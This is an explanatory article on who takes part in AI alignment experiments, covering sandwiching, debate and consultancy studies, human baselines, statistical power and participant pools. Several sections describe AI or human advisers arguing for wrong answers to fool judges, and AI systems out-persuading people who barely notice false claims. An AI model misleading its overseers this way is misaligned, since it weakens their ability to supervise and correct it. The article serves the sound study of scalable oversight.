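# Crowdworkers and Domain Experts as Participants in AI Alignment Experiments

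## Why do alignment experiments need people, and who are they?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. Much of it depends on human judgment. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. During training, developers show people several of a model's outputs, ask which is best and adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. People also select training data, audit finished systems and monitor them in use. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgments at every stage of this process and complain that hardly anyone has examined how good those judgments are.

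The arrangement works as long as the person can tell a good output from a bad one. Often they can't, and someone reading a long program, for example, may not know whether it will run. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* both for the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check and for the methods meant to solve it. The term's meaning has shifted slightly since 2016, when Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making good use of a limited amount of human supervision. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it to mean supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which quotes both definitions, there is no documented case of a leading AI company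 using such a method in production. Experiments therefore supply most of the evidence so far on whether the methods work.

Most of the methods break a hard question into easier ones or have AI systems criticise each other, then leave the decision to a person. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this assumes a single person can give a clear and correct verdict on each piece, though experts will probably still disagree about some of them. Better machine learning won't settle whether people can do this, because the question is about people.

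*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made an early case that alignment experiments need people, using a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, the systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who knew nothing about passport offices can now decide. Debate should give judges better answers than their own if they can follow arguments they could not have thought of, but if they favour arguments that flatter their biases, it should give them the same biased answers with better arguments. Irving and Askell guessed that debate fails below some threshold of judging ability, and they did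 not claim to know whether people are above it.

They also ran a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson who had been present throughout picked the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. It is hard to see how anyone would have found that flaw without a human judge.

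In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play all the parts. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, still recommends human stand-ins wherever models are not yet capable enough. Current models argue well enough to replace the human debaters. Replacing the human judge is riskier, because results from one kind of judge are a poor guide to the other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped human judges but brought most of the AI judges no comparable gain.

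### Four kinds of study

The simplest design has people judge an AI's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each participant four questions with two possible answers, one each from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first recorded their own guess and how sure they were of it. Then they questioned a language model for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. In earlier testing, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. A participant who went along with those earlier answers would score 75 percent, and could do better only by catching the wrong one.

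*Sandwiching* is a more ambitious version. Non-experts try to get expert-level answers from a capable but unreliable model, and experts supply the answers used for scoring. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people with no clinical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. Clinicians judge the result at the end. The non-experts are in the position that everyone may one day be in with stronger systems, except that in the experiment experts can catch the mistakes before they do harm.

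The name comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal. Recchia and colleagues trace the idea back to Irving and Askell, who had suggested having two specialists, one of them lying, debate a question from their field in front of a layperson. Bowman's team made the first published attempt, which they simplified by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using the answer keys of existing question sets instead of live experts.

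Another family of experiments studies *debate* and *consultancy*. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers before a judge. In consultancy, one adviser argues for a single answer, which may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The advisers had the full text and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost useless. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a deliberately harsh version of ordinary training from human feedback, with one possibly misleading source and a listener who can't check it. Carro and colleagues used the same two formats with real subjects that few people know much about. One question was whether American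 policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic flight or merely supported exploratory research.

A third kind of study measures how much access to AI raises a beginner's ability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks in a working laboratory, such as keeping a line of human cells alive through three successive transfers. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models. The other half were a *control group*, people who go through the same procedure without the thing being tested, so that researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to that thing rather than to, say, eight weeks of practice.

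Finally, people provide human baselines by taking the same test as an AI system, so that its score can be compared with theirs. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used a language model to compare pairs of automatically written research reports. To check the model's verdicts, the researchers showed ten of the pairs to 50 people with graduate training, five people to a pair. The model agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other (58 percent). Readers need to know who took the test to interpret a baseline, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and the conditions they worked under.

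All four designs require measuring what people can do by themselves. *Unaided judgment* is a person's answer without help from a language model, other than help the experiment supplies. Bowman and colleagues measured it by having participants answer exam questions with no model and no web search. Participants averaged 57 percent, compared with an estimated 90 percent for experts. *Hidden assistance* is the undisclosed use of a language model on a task meant to measure unaided judgment. It can make a control group look more capable than it is, which shrinks the apparent benefit of whatever the other group received.

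Even close supervision does not completely prevent participants from using AI. Hong's team supplied the laptops and blocked language models on both the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group said in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI tools to help them study. Excluding them did not change any conclusions. People who take part from home on their own computers don't have these blocks.

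### Where the participants come from

A *participant pool* is the population from which a study recruits. Alignment researchers use roughly five pools. The first two consist of *crowdworkers*, people who are paid to complete short tasks or studies through an online platform.

- **Open task marketplaces**, of which Amazon's Mechanical Turk is the best known, let anyone post small paid jobs for registered workers to pick up. Research is one use among many.
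- **Research panels** such as Prolific consist of people who signed up specifically to take part in studies. The researcher can filter them: Carro's team admitted only native English speakers with an approval rate of 95 percent, meaning the share of a person's earlier submissions that other researchers had accepted.
- **Contracted annotators** work through a data-labelling company, which finds, trains and pays them. They can stay on one project for a long time and talk to the researchers about it.
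- **Domain experts** are people recruited for verified knowledge of the subject that the questions are about. Researchers find them through employers and professional networks, or by filtering a large online platform for degrees and specialisms, as in *The Alien Space of Science*.
- **The researchers themselves**, with colleagues and students, fill the gaps. Of the 19 people who debated and judged for Michael's team, 6 belonged to the team and 12 were undergraduates from the university's debating society. Such people take the work seriously. Some of them also know what result the experiment is after.

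Hong's novices, who were mostly undergraduates and had to turn up in person, don't fit neatly into any of these.

| Study | Pool | People | Work per person | Relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Research panel | 507 | One debate or consultancy, for some with a group discussion | Non-experts |
| Recchia and colleagues | Research panel | 192 | Four questions, about 65 minutes with training and tests | Slightly better than guessing |
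| Bowman and colleagues | Contracted annotators | 10 | 200 questions | Careful non-experts |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Experts from an online platform | 50 | One comparison | Graduate training, computing or AI |
| Michael and colleagues | University employees, including researchers | 19 | Many sessions over several months | Skill in argument |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices on site | 153 | Up to 39 four-hour sessions | Little laboratory experience |

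Published figures on cost are patchier. Recchia's participants each received £18.16, or nearly £17 an hour. Surge AI, which supplied Bowman's annotators, paid at least $20 an hour in 2022. Both figures exclude the fee that the platform or company charges. There is no comparable going rate for specialists. Irving and Askell expected suitable expert debaters to be difficult or expensive to find, and suggested broadening expertise to include subjects like football and cricket, where knowledgeable volunteers are plentiful.

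### How many people are enough?

An *effect size* measures how large a difference is. Sometimes it is a gap in percentage points, and sometimes it is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The second kind is called Cohen's d, and by convention 0.2 counts as small. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Many researchers aim for 80 percent.

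Suppose, as an invented example, that judges who read a debate are right 70 percent of the time, judges who hear a consultant are right 60 percent of the time, and each judge answers one question. With 20 judges in each group, the expected result is 14 correct answers against 12. Chance could easily produce a gap of two, and a standard test would detect the real difference only about one time in ten. To detect it 80 percent of the time, the researchers would need about 356 judges in each group, or 712 in all.

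Researchers work out in advance how many participants they need. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, 20 in each of ten subgroups, for 80 percent power to detect a medium-sized effect, and they recruited well over twice that. Recchia and colleagues chose 192 for 85 percent power to detect a small effect. This was enough partly because their main test compared participants with a fixed number, the model's own accuracy, rather than with a second group whose scores would also vary. Even a large sample can leave too few successes to compare. In the laboratory trial, only nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence of tasks, and differences between such small counts are very hard to detect.

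In the invented case, 712 judges would cost about £13,000 before fees at the rate Recchia's team paid. If a specialist charges £150 an hour (also an invented figure), the same money would hire 86 specialists for an hour each, or 43 per group, and the chance of detecting the ten-point difference would fall to about one in six. The central trade-off in choosing participants is between many cheap ones who may know and care little and a few expensive ones who know a great deal.

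Recruiting more people who lack the relevant knowledge only gives a more precise estimate of what such people think. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), crowdsourced evaluation works well for tasks like labelling simple images but fails on questions such as whether a piece of health advice is clinically appropriate. Participants also differ in how carefully they work. Recchia's team had a rule for excluding and replacing anyone who averaged under two minutes a question or failed too many comprehension checks, whereas Bowman's ten annotators each sent back several pages of questions and comments, even though they received no bonus for correct answers.

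But a study of oversight may need people who *lack* the relevant knowledge. Two of Bowman's ten participants did so well without the model that the researchers left them out of the results. One of them scored 84 percent on the exam questions without it, while the other four in that group averaged 57 percent.

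## When should participants be non-experts, and when experts?

The other participant whom Bowman and colleagues excluded answered questions about short stories and scored 89 percent without the model, while the rest of that group averaged 49 percent. Both excluded participants beat the model's own best result. People like that can't show whether talking to a model helps someone supervise it, because they don't need the help, but they would have been very useful for writing the answer key.

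Whether participants should be experts depends on their role in the study. A judge in a sandwiching study must lack the knowledge that the questions test, while whoever supplies the correct answers must have it. People who provide a human baseline must come from the population that the study's claim is about.

The knowledge that non-experts lack can be as narrow as the contents of one short story. Any college-educated adult who is fluent in English should be able to answer the questions about the story after reading it. The story is about 5,000 words long and normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but Bowman's team allowed five minutes and Michael's team withheld it altogether. Both methods make a well-educated, careful person a non-expert for the length of the experiment.

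In the full version of sandwiching, experts both judge the result and supervise the model themselves, so that researchers know how good the result could have been. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) defines a method's effect as the gap between a model's performance under non-expert supervision and under expert supervision. Its non-expert is a user who wants software but can't say exactly what it should do. The answer keys that Bowman's team used are much cheaper than experts, but they can't show how well an expert would have done with the same model.

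### One chemistry test, three roles

Suppose some researchers have 100 hard multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry. Working alone, chemists get 90 right, a language model gets 60 and people who never studied chemistry get 35. (All these figures are invented.)

The researchers first use the questions to test debate. For each question, twenty judges read two AI systems' arguments for different answers, then choose one. Suppose the debates only raise non-chemists to the model's own score of 60. If five of the twenty judges are chemists who ignore the debates and score 90, the whole group averages 67.5. The researchers would then report that judges with debate beat the model by 7.5 points, even though the entire gain comes from the chemists' prior knowledge. Researchers can catch this by first testing everyone without the model, preferably with a cut-off for exclusion set in advance,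 since dropping people after seeing their scores invites suspicion.

If the non-chemists write the answer key, a judge who gets every question right will score only 35. The chemists' key contains ten mistakes, so the same judge would score 90. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so the judge and the author of the key may choose the same one, and the judge then gets credit for a wrong answer.

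Finally, the model's developer wants to publish a comparison with people. The model's score of 60 is well above 35 and well below 90, so the developer could truthfully say either that it beats humans or that it doesn't. Showing that the model knows more chemistry than most adults requires a broad sample of adults, while showing that it knows more than chemists requires chemists. Showing that it can do a chemist's job also requires chemists, and probably a test other than an exam.

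### What happened with GPQA

GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions by Rein, Hou and colleagues. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs answered 65 percent correctly, while skilled non-experts answered 34 percent correctly even with web access. Web access closed so little of the gap that these non-experts could once serve as judges who lacked the experts' knowledge.

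A model could also score between the non-experts and the experts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 40 percent on the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set. The comparison is loose because the human figures aren't for chemistry alone. The same announcement introduced o1, which scored about 78 percent across all the Diamond questions. OpenAI had recruited its own PhDs to take the test, and o1 was the first model to beat them. They scored just under 70 percent, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. OpenAI said this meant o1 was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

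This has since changed. Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent on GPQA. Vals AI no longer tests new models for its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. The problem is worse for sandwiching, because the experts no longer outperform the model. To keep using GPQA for sandwiching, researchers would have to use an old model or weaken a new one.

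Researchers could also look for harder material. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one feature of the old tests, such as short tasks or easy grading. Without easy grading, researchers would need experts again, since a research report or a legal brief has no answer key.

The experts scored 65 percent, so a PhD working alone gets about a third of the questions wrong. One specialist's answers would therefore make a poor answer key, even though the specialist is the right kind of participant. A good key needs a better source, such as the person who wrote the question, a published result, or several experts who discuss and resolve their disagreements.

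### When two pools rate the same text

Giving experts and non-experts the same material shows most clearly what expertise adds. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) did this with 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose writing often became incoherent within a paragraph. Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers rated the stories from 1 to 5, with three ratings per story. The workers all lived in English-speaking countries and had good records on the platform.

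| Raters | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to the prompt, human stories | Relevance to the prompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the top row come from repeating the experiment with new workers on three different days. On the worst day, the workers rated the human and GPT-2 stories about equally relevant. The teachers' relevance ratings for the two differed by 1.28 points.

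Some of what looks like expert knowledge comes from having other stories to compare with, and the teachers and workers differed in this as well as in training. Each teacher rated all 400 stories and reported needing 10 to 20 of them to settle on a scale, while most workers rated one or two. When Karpinska and colleagues showed workers a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the gap in relevance ratings rose to 0.79 points, more than half the gap in the teachers' ratings, without any change in the workers' expertise.

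The experts were not very expensive either. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowdworkers and $187.50 with the teachers, whom the researchers knew personally. Three more teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork for $262.50 per 200 stories, gave similar ratings. However, when two of the teachers met to discuss the 60 stories they had disagreed on most, one of them no longer agreed with their own earlier rating in about a fifth of cases. They resolved about 80 percent of the remaining disagreements through discussion.

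Newer models make it harder to say which pool is right. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people and AI systems imitate 50 well-known authors. The judges were 28 people from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, none of whom knew which excerpts were AI-written. When the AI systems worked from instructions and a few examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human prose (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference), while the general readers preferred the AI prose (odds ratio 1.82). After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI prose, the writers in an estimated 58 percent of comparisons and the general readers in an estimated 70 percent.

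The general readers agreed with each other much less than the writers did about the quality of the first set of excerpts. They scored 0.08 and the writers 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the general readers weren't clicking at random, since that would have produced no preference. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimated which features of a text best predicted each reader's rankings, and found a group, mostly lay readers, who cared about things like readability and varied vocabulary. These readers seem to want something different from what critics want.

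So the choice of participants should depend on the claim. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and colleagues added 131 Prolific judges to their 28 expert writers because they were interested in copyright law, where it matters whether AI text could take sales from the original books. Most people who buy books have no degree in writing. Someone who wants to claim that AI has mastered the craft should ask the expert writers. By contrast, whether GPT-2's stories are coherent has a fairly clear right answer, and the workers who rated one story at a time mostly missed it.

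### What a human baseline should specify

The phrase "human baseline" can refer to very different groups. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compares language models' cognitive abilities with those of 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Each participant received $70 for up to five hours' work and could not use AI tools. Having three groups lets readers choose the relevant comparison, but twelve people is a small sample for each, and none of the groups represents adults in general.

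*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected its baseline from 424 Prolific workers whom the platform had pre-qualified as fact checkers. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. This is a sensible baseline for how people perform with the tools they now have, but it can't show how well they judge unaided.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore recommends that developers report the number and qualifications of participants, the resources participants could use, and any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports by three developers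 against the standard and found that they included many of its recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

### Experts and ordinary participants in one study

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) needed both experts and non-experts for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They claimed that AI systems are more persuasive than skilled humans, so they recruited skilled humans to do the persuading. The people being persuaded were 6,923 ordinary Prolific participants, who earned about £12 an hour. In the main experiments, each of these participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

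| Human persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | £12 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | £30 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over ordinary workers was nearly twice its lead over the debaters. Testing only ordinary workers would have shown only that AI out-argues people with no special skill at arguing. The canvassers were the most expensive experts, but they weren't the strongest opponents. They had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them, but presumably most of those were spoken rather than typed. The debaters also had more help, including about eight hours of paid preparation and a say in which policies to argue about. The margins of error for the canvassers and debaters overlap, so the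 ranking between them could be due to chance.

Using experts as the audience would have answered a different question. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, so a study of policy specialists might have found a smaller lead. Finding thousands of specialists would also have been hard.

### Do crowdworkers resemble future overseers?

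The people who will one day supervise powerful AI systems will probably be trained and have strong reasons to get it right, rather than being crowdworkers paid £12 an hour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, similarly argues that depending on lay users and crowdworkers limits how well researchers can evaluate AI systems with the people who have a stake in them. The studies it reviewed weren't short of participants, with about 309 each on average.

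The usual argument for using non-experts is that success with them is a stronger result, because if someone with no training and little at stake can catch a model's errors by reading a debate, a professional should be able to as well. This argument applies only when the method works. If debate requires judges above some threshold of ability, as Irving and Askell suspected, crowdworkers may fall below it and professionals above it, so a failure with crowdworkers doesn't show whether debate would work with professionals.

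Success with non-experts doesn't always carry over to experts either. In the chemistry example, a model might raise non-chemists' scores from 35 to 60 by telling them textbook facts. Chemists already know those facts, so they would gain nothing, and if they deferred to the model, their scores would fall from 90 towards 60.

A better reply is that non-experts resemble future overseers only in that they know less than the system does. As long as that remains true, participants can be trained and kept interested without weakening the analogy.

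Researchers can separate care and training from subject knowledge by hiring careful people for weeks, teaching them the method, paying them well and then giving them questions from a field they have never studied. A physicist judging chemistry questions, for example, has scientific habits of mind but lacks a chemist's knowledge. Bowman's annotators and the debaters who judged for Michael's team were already close to this kind of participant. Such people cost more than crowdworkers, so it makes sense to try a method on crowdworkers first, then repeat the experiment with a smaller group of trained non-experts before concluding that the method works or fails.

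Training may also do less than the objection assumes. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, and their persuasiveness rose by a statistically insignificant 1.0 point. This coaching was for making arguments, and judging arguments may be easier to teach. The untrained audience did need help, since people's sense of whether their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

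## What have oversight experiments found with each kind of participant?

Contracted annotators, crowdworkers, freelancers and competitive debaters have all served as judges in oversight experiments. It is unclear whether more carefully chosen judges do better, although they seemed to at first. In 2022, short debates did not help Mechanical Turk workers, and in 2023, longer debates helped a group made up mostly of university debaters. The researchers had also changed almost everything else about the experiment, so the choice of judges may not explain the difference. Ordinary Prolific workers have since benefited from debate too.

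### Questioning an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues reported an early experiment in 2022 in which contracted annotators chatted with a language model about exam questions and short stories. The annotators scored substantially higher than both the model alone and people answering unaided. The researchers considered chat a trivial method and used it mainly to show that this kind of experiment was workable. The result looked promising because more sophisticated methods ought to do better.

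Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found a less impressive explanation for part of the gain. On the factual exam questions, annotators who had more than one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. If annotators were catching the model's mistakes by cross-examining it, longer conversations should have helped. The pattern fits a simpler strategy, in which annotators answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model. It doesn't prove that long conversations did harm, because people probably ask more follow-up questions when a question is hard.

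A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, even if no one catches a mistake through conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, getting 15 right by luck. Alone, the person scores 55. The model scores 65 and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model on the rest, they score 40 + 39 = 79. The 14-point gain over the model comes entirely from familiar questions that the model would have got wrong.

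With a model that scores 95, the same person using the same strategy scores 97, barely better than the model alone. If the model already knows everything the person knows, the gain is zero. Recchia and colleagues therefore expect this human advantage to shrink as models improve. Bowman's annotators evidently knew many of the exam answers, since they averaged 57 percent unaided, far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

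A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia's team cites, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The partnerships tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

For their own first experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that their 192 Prolific participants were unlikely to know much about. They varied a bonus for good answers and had half of the participants read the model's arguments for *both* answers before questioning it. They found no overall advantage to either reading both arguments or not doing so. Reading both improved accuracy when the model's original answer was wrong, but it was wrong on only one question in four.

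The measured benefit of an oversight method depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose that reading both arguments raises judges' accuracy by 12 points when the adviser is wrong and lowers it by 4 points when the adviser is right (both figures are invented). If the adviser is right three-quarters of the time, the two effects cancel out. If the adviser is right only half the time, as in consultancy, the same judges would gain 4 points. Two experiments can therefore produce different results for the same method even if their participants are identical.

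In a second experiment, participants used the web to check long answers written by GPT-4, and one group also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. Letting non-experts look things up therefore does not reliably make up for their lack of knowledge.

### Short debates with crowdworkers and freelancers

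Researchers tested debate on people before they had AI systems that could argue well. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues recruited judges on Mechanical Turk for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They gave 400 workers a paid reading test. Of these, 249 qualified by scoring above 90 percent, and 194 became judges.

The questions were mostly about science-fiction stories, and each had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Freelance writers who had read the story wrote a short argument for each answer and chose up to three supporting quotations. The judges had 90 seconds with the full story, too little time to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some also saw both the quotations and the arguments.

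The quotations improved judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. For roughly half of the questions, earlier readers had confirmed in two different ways that the wrong answer was tempting. On those questions, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the story and quotations, and 71.7 percent with the story, quotations and arguments.

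Carelessness is a poor explanation for why the arguments didn't help the crowdworkers. Parrish and colleagues mixed in some very easy questions, and the typical worker got 89 percent of them right. Distrust may have been more important. Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. This was reasonable, since half of the arguments defended a wrong answer. The workers who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

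One argument per side may have been too little, since neither writer had to respond to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. They also moved from Mechanical Turk to the freelance site Upwork, partly because they wanted judges who would finish a whole batch of questions. They hired 32 of 144 applicants, preferring people such as teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 best performers after a trial round.

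These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They were right 74.8 percent of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8 percent with the first arguments, and 72.2 percent with the counter-arguments. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When the researchers changed the bonuses to make abstaining more attractive, judges abstained much more often, but the arguments still made no reliable difference.

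The sixteen hand-picked freelancers showed no sign of a benefit, which suggests that the format was more to blame than unskilled judges for the Mechanical Turk results. The evidence is modest because the sample was small, and the time limit and pay had changed along with the participants.

### Longer debates among trained debaters

A year later, Michael and colleagues drew their questions from the same collection of stories. Their 19 participants were all New York University employees. Twelve were student debaters who had each competed for at least a year. Six were researchers, three of whom also had debating experience, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Participants learned the right answer after every debate, and later met regularly to discuss the debates that had gone wrong.

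Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. The debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key.

The statistical evidence for the ten-point gap is not very strong. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 4 percent of the time, or 5 percent after accounting for differences in judges' skill. The team also didn't add consultancy until June 2023, four months after the debates began. By then some participants had changed, and those who remained had much more practice at debate than at consultancy.

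Michael's team also had people from the same group judge GPT-4. With GPT-4 arguing, judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, so debate's advantage disappeared even though the judges were just as trained and motivated as before. The clearest difference was that human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, whereas GPT-4 did so only 13 percent of the time. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About a third of what it quoted in debates was text the judge had already seen quoted, compared with 3 percent for the human debaters.

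These findings about GPT-4 are now out of date, given how newer AI systems performed against elite debaters in Hackenburg's experiments. But they still show that good judges alone don't make debate look better than consultancy, because the result also depends on who is arguing.

Trained and motivated judges also made ordinary mistakes. In 38 percent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25 percent, the judge had stopped the debate after one round, before either debater could expose a lie in the other's opening statement.

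### Why the participants can't take the credit

It is tempting to read these experiments as showing that crowdworkers can't judge debates and trained people can. Here is what changed between them.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one round | Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | 16 freelancers | 19 university employees |
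| Judges' practice | Reading test, then the right answer after each question | Trial round, then the bonus earned after each question | Months of debating and judging, with group reviews |
| Judges' reward | 15 cents a question and 40 more if right | Bonus based on accuracy and confidence | Hourly pay and a place on a leaderboard |
| Access to the story | All of it for 90 seconds | All of it, within a five-minute limit | Only what the debaters quoted |
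| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | Until the judge ended it |
| Could judges ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Who argued | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Compared with | The same material without arguments | The same material without arguments | Consultancy |

The last row matters most because the two teams asked different questions. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and some quotations, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing advisers are better than one who may be lying. Both answers could be true of the same judges, since a debate might add nothing to a good set of quotations and still be much safer than relying on a skilled liar with no opponent.

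Michael's team did not test judges who saw the quotations without the arguments, so their experiment can't show how much the arguments contributed. The amount of quotation can't explain their result, since consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8 percent compared with 3.5 percent). But a dishonest consultant can withhold the passage that settles the question, while in a debate the other side can quote it. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

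Access to the story also affects how useful an argument can be. A judge who can search the full text for 90 seconds has a source of information that nobody has slanted, and Michael and colleagues suspect that this is why the earlier judges paid little attention to the arguments. Their own judges started with almost no idea of the answer and had no source of information besides the arguments.

The people arguing also had different incentives. In the Mechanical Turk study, writers earned 50 cents each time a judge in the preliminary rounds chose a wrong answer they had argued for, but only 10 cents for a right one. The researchers paid more for wrong answers because they are harder to defend, but this also gave the dishonest side more to gain. These writers never had to face another reply, whereas the judge in Michael's debates could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied risked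 exposure.

Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain the better result. Michael and colleagues point to the length of the debates, the judge's questions and the hidden story, rather than to their judges' talent. They warn against comparing their accuracy figures directly with the earlier ones.

To isolate the effect of the participants, a researcher would recruit crowdworkers and trained debaters as judges, then randomly assign people from each pool to short or long debates, keeping the questions, the debaters and the pay the same. If both pools gained from long debates and neither gained from short ones, the format would explain the gain. If only the trained judges gained from long debates, the participants would matter as well. Comparing crowdworkers in short debates with trained judges in long ones omits two of the four groups in this design.

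### Crowdworkers judging longer debates

Later experiments partly fill in one of the missing cases, crowdworkers in longer debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue over factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They screened 650 people on Prolific and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Judges recorded an initial answer, then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and could ask questions during the rounds. Each session took about 11 minutes, and most judges did several.

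| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (448 sessions) | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy (448 sessions) | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate's final ten-point lead is about the same as in Michael's experiment, but here crowdworkers judged and an AI argued. The judges already knew something about the subject, as their initial scores show. They were also more carefully chosen than most crowdworkers, though Rahman and colleagues had screened them for their beliefs, not for skill in argument.

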